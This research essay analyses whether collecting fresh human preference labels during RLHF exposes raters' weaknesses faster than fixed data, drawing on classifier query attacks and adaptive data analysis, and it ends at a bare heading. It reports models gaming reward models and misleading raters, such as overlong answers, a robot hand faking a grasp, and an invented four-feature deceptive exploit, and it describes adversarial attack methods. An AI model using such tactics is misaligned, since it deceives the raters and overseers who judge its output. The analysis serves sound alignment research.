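# Fixed and Freshly Collected Preference Data: How Adaptive Questioning Affects the Discovery of Human Raters' Weaknesses

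## How preference training puts questions to human raters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare pairs of answers, and training makes a language model more likely to give the sort of answers they chose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Forty contractors supplied the judgments. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

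A developer can collect raters' judgments once, before training, or keep asking raters to judge the newest model's answers. The second method somewhat resembles a query attack, in which an attacker sends inputs to a target and uses the replies to choose the next inputs. Raters miss subtle errors and are impressed by confident prose. Repeatedly asking them questions shaped by their last replies might expose these weaknesses faster than collecting all the judgments once. It might also have the opposite effect, since fresh judgments correct mistakes that a fixed dataset leaves in place. Predicting which effect should be stronger requires a fairly exact account of who is asked what during training.

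### From one comparison to a reward

In a single comparison, a rater reads a Reddit post and two short summaries of it, then picks the better summary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 such comparisons with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Each record holds a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, but not the reason for the choice.

To learn from such records, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which every answer has a hidden score $r$, the reward, and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

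$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

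In this formula, the "reward" $r$ measures raters' approval, which can differ from an answer's quality. If a confident tone reliably misleads raters into approving answers, confident answers have a high $r$, and even a perfect estimate of $r$ will include that error.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that the model also assumes preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), while real choices sometimes aren't, especially when the data pool many people. They put the accuracy of Bradley-Terry models in practice at around 70%. Some of the shortfall is presumably due to disagreement between people, since the researchers in the summary project agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

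A reward model is a neural network $r_\phi$, usually a language model with an extra output for the score, that developers fit to the comparisons by minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A reward model is useful because, once fitted, it can score any answer to any prompt, including answers quite unlike those the raters saw. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning that followed used another 31,000 prompts without human labels.

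### The KL penalty and what it allows

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, written $\pi$, to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's answers. It is zero when training has not changed the model, and it grows as the model favours answers that it used to give rarely. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the term keeps the model from collapsing onto a single type of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

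This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

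The best model is the starting distribution multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and rescaled. If the starting model gives some kind of answer 1% of the time, and the reward for that kind exceeds that of all other answers by $3\beta$, the multiplier is about 20 and the share rises to about 17%. Halving $\beta$ raises the multiplier to about 400 and the share to about 80%. The arithmetic is the same whether the extra reward reflects better answers or a weakness of the raters, so a stronger penalty (a larger $\beta$) reduces the increase in either case.

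### DPO, which skips the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. If the optimal model follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute, but the Bradley-Terry formula needs only differences between rewards for the same prompt, and there it cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the language model on the comparisons directly. With $h(y)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, it is:

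$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It needs no separate reward model, and the language model generates nothing during training.

The loss contains the probabilities of only the two stored answers, but each update also changes the probabilities of other answers, because all answers share the same network parameters and their probabilities must sum to 1. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that the loss constrains only the margin within the pair. If both answers start at 10% and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%, the margin improves a great deal, but nearly 15 percentage points of probability move to answers that no rater compared.

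Training real models to prefer one answer over another can make the preferred answer less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. In a more practical test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. They attribute the effect to pairs whose two answers have very similar internal representations, and removing those pairs largely prevented it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the two answers in the stored pair during training and found that it gradually declined.

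Researchers disagree about how bad this can get. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) construct a case with three possible answers and one stored comparison, between the first two. The loss reaches its minimum as soon as the rejected answer has probability zero, so a model can minimize it while giving the third answer 90% of the time, even though the starting model never gave that answer. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) replies that training cannot produce such a model, because an answer that starts with probability zero stays at zero. It also suggests that the wider problem may be mild outside extreme synthetic cases. The argument about exact zeros is correct, but it offers little protection in practice because a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability. In a second toy experiment by Xu and colleagues,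 with a small trained network, DPO raised the probability of an uncompared answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

In these failures, probability shifts to unseen answers as a side effect of training. DPO has no step that tests those answers and keeps the ones that people would wrongly approve.

### Three arrangements

In preference training, questions can therefore go to people, to a stand-in for people, or to no one. The letters in this table refer to these three arrangements throughout.

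| Arrangement | What training queries | Do later questions to people depend on earlier replies? |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** DPO on fixed preference data | Nothing | No |
| **B.** On-policy sampling, scored by a reward model fitted to fixed data and then frozen | The reward model, on the current model's newest answers | No |
| **C.** Repeated rounds of fresh labels | People, on answers from the current or a recent model, and usually a reward model refitted after each round | Yes |

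Arrangement B is highly adaptive, but it questions only the reward model. Throughout the run, the scores on one batch of answers change the model that writes the next batch. The human raters finished their work before this began, so B is closer to a transfer attack, which the attacker prepares on a stand-in and then uses on the real target.

Arrangement C normally includes B, because between rounds of labeling the language model trains against the latest reward model, as it does in B. The raters' replies change the reward model, which changes the language model, which writes the answers the raters see next. C with a single round is the same as B, so they differ in the number of rounds of adaptivity.

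Some versions of C also choose which questions to ask. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system in which a person compared pairs of video clips of a simulated robot, and the program selected the pairs where it was most uncertain which clip was better. It learned a backflip from about 900 judgments, which took the person less than an hour. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar method for language models, with a second model that supplies answers that differ from the main model's in the most uncertain ways.

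The terms "online" and "offline" do not match these distinctions. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) define "offline" learning as training that cannot query the source of preferences any further. Yet their own "online" recipe takes its labels from a preference model, because human labels cost too much, which makes it B. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure "offline", although they alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to people and retraining on everything collected so far, which makes it C. Checking who answers the questions is safer than relying on either term.

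Real systems have used C and mixtures. Xiong and colleagues report that Anthropic (for Claude) and Meta (for Llama 2) typically repeated the cycle every week, with crowdworkers judging the newest models. Meta started with 1.5 million existing comparisons and kept them in the mix throughout. InstructGPT was closer to B. Ouyang and colleagues write that labelling and training "can be iterated continuously", but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning.

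### Fooling the reward model and fooling the rater

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things that training might increase: how often answers are correct, how often a person with limited time approves of them, and the score that training uses. People may approve of incorrect answers, and the score may not match their approval.

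A reward-model exploit is a kind of answer that the reward model scores highly but people would not. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention that in OpenAI's experiments in the InstructGPT setting, heavily optimized models wrote very long answers even where people would have preferred a short one. They suggest that if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and training then makes answers longer even when the extra length no longer improves them.

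A rater exploit is a kind of answer that people rate more highly than its true quality warrants. In a famous example from OpenAI's 2017 system, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The reward model correctly predicted that the person watching would approve, but that person was wrong about the grasp.

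Showing the answer to fresh raters helps distinguish a reward model's error from a weakness in the raters. If they reject the answer, the error was only in the reward model. If they approve it and an independent check finds it bad, the raters were fooled. A preference for length can be either kind of error, since people sometimes like long answers too. In the summary experiments, the share of raters who preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones dropped by about 5 percentage points after a correction for length, though Stiennon and colleagues note that a longer summary may be better, depending on how much one values brevity over coverage.

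Fresh labels help correct reward-model exploits but reinforce rater exploits. DeepMind (2017), OpenAI's partner on the robot project, argued that with repeated feedback "a human can spot and correct any undesired behaviours". This argument works well for reward-model exploits, since a rater can mark down an overlong answer and the next reward model is trained on that label. It fails for rater exploits, because the rater approves of the behaviour and the new label adds to the evidence in its favour. The robot hand was a rater exploit that arose under arrangement C, with a person in the loop throughout. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the person to judge.

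So C can find a rater exploit, but early cases don't settle whether it does so more readily than A or B. Stiennon and colleagues describe a previous OpenAI project that collected labels "in an online manner" and produced summaries made largely of copied sentences, which the labelers liked but the researchers thought fairly poor. In their own project they switched to large batches, and labelers came to agree with researchers 77% of the time. But they also trained and monitored the labelers much more closely and used far larger models, so the change of schedule may have had little to do with the result.

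A language model can also learn to exploit raters' weaknesses without anyone asking people new questions. A reward model that imitates raters well also imitates their weaknesses, and a language model trained against it can learn tricks that work on both the reward model and the raters. Wen and colleagues found this under arrangement B.

### The approval gap

The approval gap, used from here on to measure rater exploitation, is the rise in raters' approval over training minus the rise in independently checked quality.

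$$\text{approval gap} = (\text{approval}_{\text{after}} - \text{approval}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{quality}_{\text{after}} - \text{quality}_{\text{before}})$$

Approval and quality have to be measured on a common scale. Wen and colleagues made this simple by choosing tasks where every answer is right or wrong. Approval is the percentage of answers that people judge correct, and quality is the percentage that are correct. In their three set-ups (two in question answering, one in programming), approval rose by 9.4, 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed, so nearly all of the rise widened the gap between the two. Essays and advice have no answer key, so someone has to decide what counts as an independent check. Slower, more expert judges are the obvious choice, but they can share some of the ordinary raters' blind spots.

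The approval gap can be small even when training has gone badly. If a model exploits the reward model by filling its answers with padding that everybody dislikes, approval and quality fall together and the gap may stay near zero. Fresh labels should prevent that kind of failure in C, which leaves C freer than B to raise approval by any means that works on people, whether by giving good answers or by exploiting raters' weaknesses. C could then show both better answers and a larger approval gap, so a comparison with B needs to report quality as well as the gap.

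The question can now be put precisely: **for the same number of human labels and the same KL divergence from the starting model, does C produce a larger approval gap than A or B?**

Both conditions keep the comparison fair. More labels improve the reward model under any schedule, so if C used more labels than A and B, its results would show little about adaptivity. With a total of 30,000 labels, A and B collect them all at the start, while C might collect 6,000 in each of five rounds. Fixing the KL divergence guards against one model showing a larger gap merely because it trained for longer and moved further from its starting point.

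The KL condition is weaker than it looks. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between different methods. They found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A model can also drift in ways that add KL without affecting reward, or change its behaviour a lot through a small, well-aimed change that adds little KL. B and C can share the same training algorithm, so comparing them is fairly reliable, but A is harder to compare with either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tracks DPO and its relatives against KL, and finds that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning describes them well too. A can therefore be plotted against KL alongside B and C, but equal KL need not mean equal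 pressure on the raters' weak points, so comparing whole curves is safer than comparing single points.

Here, "adaptive" means only that earlier replies help to choose later questions. A training process can be adaptive in this sense without containing any model of the rater or any aim to deceive the rater. Security researchers often use "adaptive attack" differently, for an attack designed around a particular defence. For example, if a defender blurs every image before classifying it, the attacker builds images that still work after blurring. Whether an attack is adaptive in that sense doesn't depend on how many queries it sends to its target, and it may send none.

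## Why choosing each query from earlier answers strengthens attacks on classifiers

Researchers have studied query attacks most closely on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. The attacker starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and changes it slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, until the label is wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a label the attacker chose beforehand, which is much harder. Researchers can measure how much queries help by attacking the same classifier with and without them.

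### How a query attack improves a picture

In the easier setting, the classifier returns a probability for each label. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, describe a simple attack for this setting, called SimBA:

1. The attacker sends the picture and notes the probability of the correct label, say 90%.
2. The attacker picks a small change at random from a fixed list, such as making one pixel slightly redder, and sends the changed picture.
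3. If the probability falls, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries the opposite change, and drops both if neither helps.
4. The attacker repeats this from the improved picture, within a limit on the total change, until the label flips.

The attack is adaptive because it starts again from the improved picture. In a neural network, the effect of one change depends on the others, so a list of good changes made at the start soon becomes inaccurate. If each change had the same effect whatever else was in the picture, the attacker could test every change on the original picture and then combine the ones that helped.

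NES, another query attack, works in batches. The attacker sends $N$ copies of the picture $x$, each with a different pattern of faint random noise $u_i$, and uses the replies $f$ to estimate which direction raises the target label's probability fastest:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f(x+\delta u_i)}{\delta}\,u_i$$

Here $\delta$ is the strength of the noise. Patterns that received a high probability get more weight in the average. The attacker moves the picture a step in the direction $\hat g$ and sends the next batch based on the updated picture. Repeated rounds of fresh labels (arrangement C) follow much the same steps.

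Attacks are harder when the classifier returns only its top label. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the label typically changes only when a picture crosses the boundary between two categories, so most queries elsewhere give the attacker no information. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a targeted attack of this kind that therefore begins with a real picture of the target category. The attacker notes only whether each pixel value in this reference picture is higher or lower than in the original, and pushes the original in that direction. One query shows whether the push produces the target label. If it doesn't, the attacker rotates, crops or recolours the reference and tries again. Once a push works, the attacker reverses it in blocks of pixels, keeping each reversal that lets a weaker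 push succeed, and then moves on to smaller blocks.

A large part of the difficulty is finding a first push that produces the target label. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, pushing a picture towards one from the target category produced that label 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a picture from another category. An older attack that started without a reference picture never succeeded within 5,000 queries. GuidedRay succeeded on 40% of pictures with one reference and 77% with thirty, although Yuan and colleagues allowed quite large changes, of up to a fifth of the brightness range.

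### Attacking without replies

In a transfer attack on an image classifier, the stand-in is another classifier for the same task. The attacker has full access to the stand-in's parameters, so they can calculate exactly how each pixel affects its output and adjust the image as many times as needed without querying the target. They then submit the finished image to the target once. The attack works if the two classifiers share the weakness.

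In 2019, pictures prepared on stand-in models seldom seemed to fool large classifiers, at least in targeted attacks. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) attacked an ImageNet classifier with 100 pictures, aiming each at the label that the classifier rated least likely. Pictures prepared on a single stand-in worked at most 0.2% of the time, and pictures prepared on several at once worked 3.4% of the time. Of two query attacks, AutoZOOM worked 95.4% of the time and took about 44,000 queries per success on average, while NES worked 100% of the time and took about 19,000. The stand-ins still helped, because starting the query attacks from stand-in pictures that had failed to fool the classifier reduced these averages to about 30,000 and 14,000.

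Even then the gap was much smaller on simpler tasks. Targeted transfer worked about 63% of the time on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. The gap has since shrunk on ImageNet too. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested a large set of transfer attacks under one protocol. The best targeted method, using a single stand-in to prepare its attacks, succeeded on 41% to 94% of pictures across seven other undefended classifiers. They allowed slightly larger changes than the 2019 study (about 6% of the brightness range instead of 5%), but that can't account for a rise from 0.2%.

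Some new attacks hardly fit either category. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports 93.7% targeted success on an ImageNet classifier with an average of 2.12 queries. An attacker can't learn much from two replies, so the attack's success must come almost entirely from training its own model beforehand.

Attack results differ when classifiers are defended. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. The best method in the tests by Wang and colleagues succeeded less than 3% of the time against four of the five defences. Another method, OPS, succeeded 36% to 70% of the time against the defences but only 13% to 34% against undefended classifiers. Adversarial training also weakens query attacks, reducing GuidedRay's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 81% to 5.7%.

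Two studies compare transfer and query attacks. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran untargeted attacks on defended ImageNet classifiers, including a query attack that uses the classifier's scores (Square) and one that uses only its labels (SignFlip). Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers using ten stand-in models and, separately, using 500 queries to the target per picture.

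| Target and study | Success of transfer attacks | Success of query attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ImageNet classifier, targeted (Suya and colleagues) | 0.2–3.4% | 95–100% |
| Three ImageNet classifiers with standard adversarial training, untargeted (Djilani and colleagues) | 1–3% | 15–21% with scores, 4–5% with labels |
| Four larger ImageNet classifiers with stronger defences, untargeted (Djilani and colleagues) | 0.2–1.1% | 9% with scores, 1–2% with labels |
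| CIFAR-10 classifier, default training, untargeted (Zimmer and Karame) | 100% | 74% |
| The same with a learning rate 1,000 times lower (Zimmer and Karame) | 52% | 87% |

Queries usually help, but not always. In the last two rows, changing a single training setting reverses which attack does better. Zimmer and Karame explain this by smoothness, meaning how gradually a classifier's output changes with its input. A query attacker has to change a picture more to flip a smooth target's label, but pictures prepared on stand-ins transfer well to a smooth target because stand-ins are usually smooth too. Lowering the learning rate makes the target less smooth, which hurts transfer attacks and helps query attacks.

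The amount of information in each reply seems to matter about as much as getting replies at all. On the defended ImageNet classifiers, the label-only query attack did only slightly better than the best transfer attacks, so most of Square's advantage over transfer attacks presumably came from seeing scores, though Square and the label-only attack also differ in other ways.

A better stand-in can also make up for a lack of queries. When Djilani and colleagues replaced an ordinary stand-in with an adversarially trained one, the success rate of a transfer attack called GHOST against their most robust target rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. Square, which queries the target many times, reached 8.7%. In training against a frozen reward model (arrangement B), the reward model is a stand-in for the raters. An attacker usually has to use a stand-in trained separately from the target, whereas developers fit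 a reward model to the raters' own replies. So B may be a transfer attack with an unusually good stand-in, at least for answers like those the raters saw.

Arrangement C also refits the stand-in as new replies arrive. Attackers have tried this with mixed results. Suya and colleagues retrained their stand-ins on the labels returned during query attacks and did not find this generally useful. Yang and colleagues trained theirs to match both the target's output and how that output changed from one query to the next, which reduced the number of queries they needed.

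### Query complexity

All these figures depend on the particular attack, and a cleverer one might need fewer queries. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, define a measure that doesn't depend on any one attack. They start with the share of inputs on which an attacker who knows everything about the classifier could cause an error with a change of limited size. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker reach half that share, for at least 99% of the training sets the classifier might have learned from. This second attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning method, but not the training set.

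After the queries end, the attacker must commit to a rule for altering any input, including inputs that never came up. In this respect the definition is closer to preference training than the per-picture counts above are, because training also produces a general way of answering.

They prove a lower bound. Let $p$ be the largest share of the possible classifiers on which any single fixed rule succeeds, and let $\kappa$ be the attacker's permitted chance of failure. Then the number of queries $q$ satisfies

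$$q \;\ge\; \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{p}.$$

Each query gets a yes-or-no answer, so $q$ queries can distinguish at most $2^q$ cases. If the best fixed rule works on one possible classifier in a million, the attacker needs about 20 queries.

This bound implies that attacking a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training example, can require a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. This holds even for a simple task with points on two parallel lines, when the attacker must come within some constant factor of the full-knowledge error. Each stretch of the boundary depends only on the examples near it, so learning about one stretch doesn't help the attacker with another.

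Raters' errors can be local in this way. A rater may have the wrong date for one battle, which reveals nothing about other dates, so a training process would have to discover such errors one at a time. But a tendency to trust confident prose affects judgments on almost every subject, so a modest number of comparisons can reveal it. A training process that can ask only a limited number of questions should therefore be more likely to find broad weaknesses than isolated ones.

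### When earlier replies help: an illustration

How much adaptivity helps depends on whether partial success earns anything. The following example is invented, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic.

Suppose an exploit combines four features in one answer: an exact figure, a cited source for it, a description of how the source measured it, and a firm verdict at the end. The figure is wrong, but raters have no time to check. Each feature appears in 10% of the starting model's answers, independently of the others, so one answer in 10,000 has all four. Raters would have to compare about 5,000 pairs to see the combination once, and a reward model would learn very little from one example.

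**Each feature helps an answer only when the previous ones are present.** For example, a citation impresses raters only if the answer contains a figure for it to support. Suppose the developer can collect 2,000 pairs and collects them all at once. Of the 4,000 answers, about 400 will have the first feature, 40 the first two and 4 the first three. Probably none will have all four. A reward model fitted to these pairs can learn the value of the first feature and perhaps the second. Arrangement B will then produce plenty of answers with both, and a tenth of those will also have the third, but the pairs contain almost no evidence of the third feature's value.

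Suppose the same 2,000 pairs are split into four rounds of 500. In the first round, about 90 pairs have the first feature in exactly one of the two answers. If raters prefer that answer 70% of the time, it wins 63 to 27, which is very unlikely to be chance. If training on this result makes the first feature nearly certain, almost every answer in the second round has it. A tenth of the answers have the second feature, so about 90 pairs again differ in that feature. The remaining two rounds complete the exploit.

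The example relies on each round making the rewarded feature nearly certain. If training made each feature appear in only half of all answers, one answer in eight would have the first three by the fourth round, and about 12 of that round's 1,000 answers would have all four. The limit on KL divergence doesn't favour either schedule, because a model that always gives the full combination has a KL divergence of at least $\ln(10{,}000) \approx 9.2$ from the starting model, however it was trained.

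When each feature wins raters' approval on its own, the fixed data is enough to discover the exploit, and fresh labels add little. About 360 of the 2,000 pairs differ in any given feature, so the reward model can learn the value of all four from answers that mostly contain one at a time. Training against the reward model then combines the features and may produce an exploit that no rater has seen.

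When raters reward only the full combination, adaptive questioning doesn't help, because they respond to partial versions as they do to ordinary answers. Four rounds of 500 pairs have the same one-in-three chance of containing the combination as 2,000 pairs collected at once.

Researchers who study search algorithms call these cases LeadingOnes, OneMax and Needle, and count the queries that the best possible algorithm needs with $n$ features. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021), citing earlier proofs, puts this number on the order of $n/\log n$ for OneMax and at $2^{n-1}+0.5$ for Needle, which is over 500 million with 30 features. For LeadingOnes, Doerr and Winzen (2012) show in *Black-Box Complexity* that fewer than order $n \log n$ queries are enough, even when the algorithm learns only how the candidates rank against each other, which is the kind of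 information raters' comparisons provide. According to *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), the numbers of queries that adaptive and non-adaptive search need differ by large factors for most problems but are the same for some, such as Needle.

These algorithms can test any combination of features, whereas a language model mostly samples answers it already tends to give. With four features, an algorithm that tries each of the 16 combinations in turn finds the right one after 8.5 queries on average. The language model in the example needs 10,000 answers to find it.

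The rater weaknesses that researchers have described most often, such as a preference for long or confident answers, seem to involve features that each raise ratings on their own. If so, a fixed dataset can already reveal them, and fresh labels should help mainly with finding more elaborate exploits, whose later parts depend on the earlier ones. How common those exploits are is an empirical question.

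### How far raters resemble classifiers

A rater's choice between two answers is more useful to an attacker than a yes-or-no label from a classifier, though both carry at most one bit of information. The label changes only when the picture crosses a boundary, while a rater can say which of two answers is better even when both are good or both are bad. An attacker using SimBA needs only such a comparison at each step, to tell whether the last change was an improvement. Raters' replies therefore fall somewhere between labels and full scores in usefulness, so the poor results of label-only attacks don't necessarily carry over to them.

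Human raters are also noisy, which weakens the attack. Djilani and colleagues mention in their review of defences that some developers protect classifiers by adding random noise to queries or to the network's internal features. Human answers are noisy without this step. If a feature wins 70% of comparisons, about 25 comparisons are enough to put the result two standard errors from an even split. If it wins 55%, about 400 are needed. Noise therefore hides weak exploits much better than strong ones. It doesn't hide mistakes that nearly all raters share, because averaging over more raters makes those mistakes clearer.

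The number of queries needed is a bigger obstacle. At the rate NES used queries, a budget the size of the whole OpenAI summary dataset would cover attacks on only three pictures. A query attacker can also react to every reply or small batch, whereas a labelling programme might update its model once a week. Attacks can still work well with batched queries. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) introduces one that batches its queries even for a single picture, and on CIFAR-10 it needs far fewer queries than Square. Still, a handful of labelling rounds is very few by the standards of this field. The reward model partly makes up for this by answering millions of questions cheaply between rounds.

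An attacker needs only one altered picture to fool a classifier, but a model in training has to learn a habit that works across many prompts. With classifiers, broad attacks like this are harder. Djilani and colleagues tested a single pattern designed to fool a classifier on most pictures, and it worked 7% of the time on an undefended target, while LGV, a strong transfer attack that alters each picture separately, worked 87% of the time. This comparison somewhat understates what a language model can do, because a habit such as sounding certain can take a different form in each answer, while a fixed pattern of pixels can't adapt. Training can also reuse what it gains from each query. The 19,000 queries that fool a classifier about one picture are of little use for the next, but comparisons on thousands of different prompts all provide evidence about the same habit, and once the model has learned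 it, it can use it without further questions.

Language models also have more freedom to change their output. Attacks on pictures have to keep their changes small, often within 4/255 of the brightness range, so that people don't notice them. A language model can completely change an answer's length, tone and content, and the KL penalty does little to discourage confident prose, because such prose is not improbable under the original model.

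The most important difference between attacking a classifier and training on preferences is probably the goal. An attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a wrong label, so every useful reply brings the attacker closer to an error. Preference training rewards whatever raters approve of, and they often approve of an answer because it is good. When real improvement is easy, much of the training pressure goes towards better answers, and adaptive questioning speeds up that improvement too. When the model can't find better answers, or raters can't recognise them, training is more likely to exploit the raters' weaknesses.

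A classifier also stays fixed throughout an attack, while people can learn. Developers can retrain raters, give them more time or make the answers easier to judge, as OpenAI did with the robot hand. The next round of labels reflects these corrections under C, but under B they don't change the frozen reward model, which still predicts the raters' earlier judgments.

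## What theory says about fixed and fresh preference data

A frozen reward model also keeps any errors that came from the particular comparisons in its training data. Reinforcement learning can find these errors just by repeatedly scoring answers. Statisticians study a very similar problem, called adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst keeps querying one dataset and uses each result to choose the next query.

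### Why reusing one sample is risky

An analyst has $n$ records sampled at random from a large population. Each question is about a population average, such as the share of people who own a car, and an answer is accurate if it is within $\alpha$ of the true value. The obvious method is to report the sample average.

Suppose the analyst writes down all $m$ questions before hearing any answers. By a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality), a sample average misses by more than $\alpha$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\alpha^2}$, so the chance that any of the $m$ averages misses is at most $m$ times that. Keeping this chance below $\delta$ takes

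$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\alpha^2}$$

records. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, a thousand questions need about 2,100 records and a million questions need only about 3,500.

This reasoning fails when questions depend on earlier answers, because those answers can lead the analyst to questions on which the sample is unusual. For example, an analyst might have 1,000 records, each with a yes-or-no label and 1,000 yes-or-no features, all set by separate coin flips. The analyst asks how often each feature matches the label. The true answer is always 50%, and most of the sample averages fall between 47% and 53%. The analyst then reverses every feature that matched less than half the time, predicts each label by a majority vote of all 1,000 features, and asks how often the prediction is right. The sample average is now about 79%, but the true value is still 50%.

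The analyst used earlier answers only once. For small errors, the final answer in this example is off by about $0.32\sqrt{m/n}$. Keeping that error within $\alpha$ takes about $0.1\,m/\alpha^2$ records, so the sample now has to grow in proportion to the number of questions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that this is unavoidable for anyone who reports exact sample averages. An analyst can ask about as many questions as there are records, reconstruct nearly the whole dataset from the answers, and then ask a question for which the dataset is unrepresentative. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, note that a second batch of questions is enough to change the dependence from $\log m$ to $m$.

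Reporting less exact answers greatly reduces the number of records needed. Bassily, Smith and colleagues (2015) showed in *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in Adaptive Data Analysis* that about $\sqrt{m}/\alpha^2$ records are enough if the method adds carefully chosen random noise to each average. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduced this to about $\sqrt{m}/\alpha + 1/\alpha^2$ in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, which nearly matches the known lower limit. For a fixed accuracy, $n$ records can therefore support roughly $n^2$ adaptive questions.

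*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) proves that computationally efficient methods can't do much better in general, under a standard cryptographic assumption and for records with enough attributes. In the proof, an analyst who knows the population uses the answers to identify the records in the sample, then asks a question whose answer on those records differs greatly from its answer on the population. Methods allowed exponential running time can answer far more questions if the set of possible records isn't too large.

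The limit is also much looser when the questions come in a few large batches. With $r$ rounds, about $r \log m/\alpha^2$ records are enough. An analyst who knows where each round begins can get by with this many by using a new block of records for each round. Dwork and colleagues give an efficient method that works without that knowledge.

### Repeated scoring with a frozen reward model

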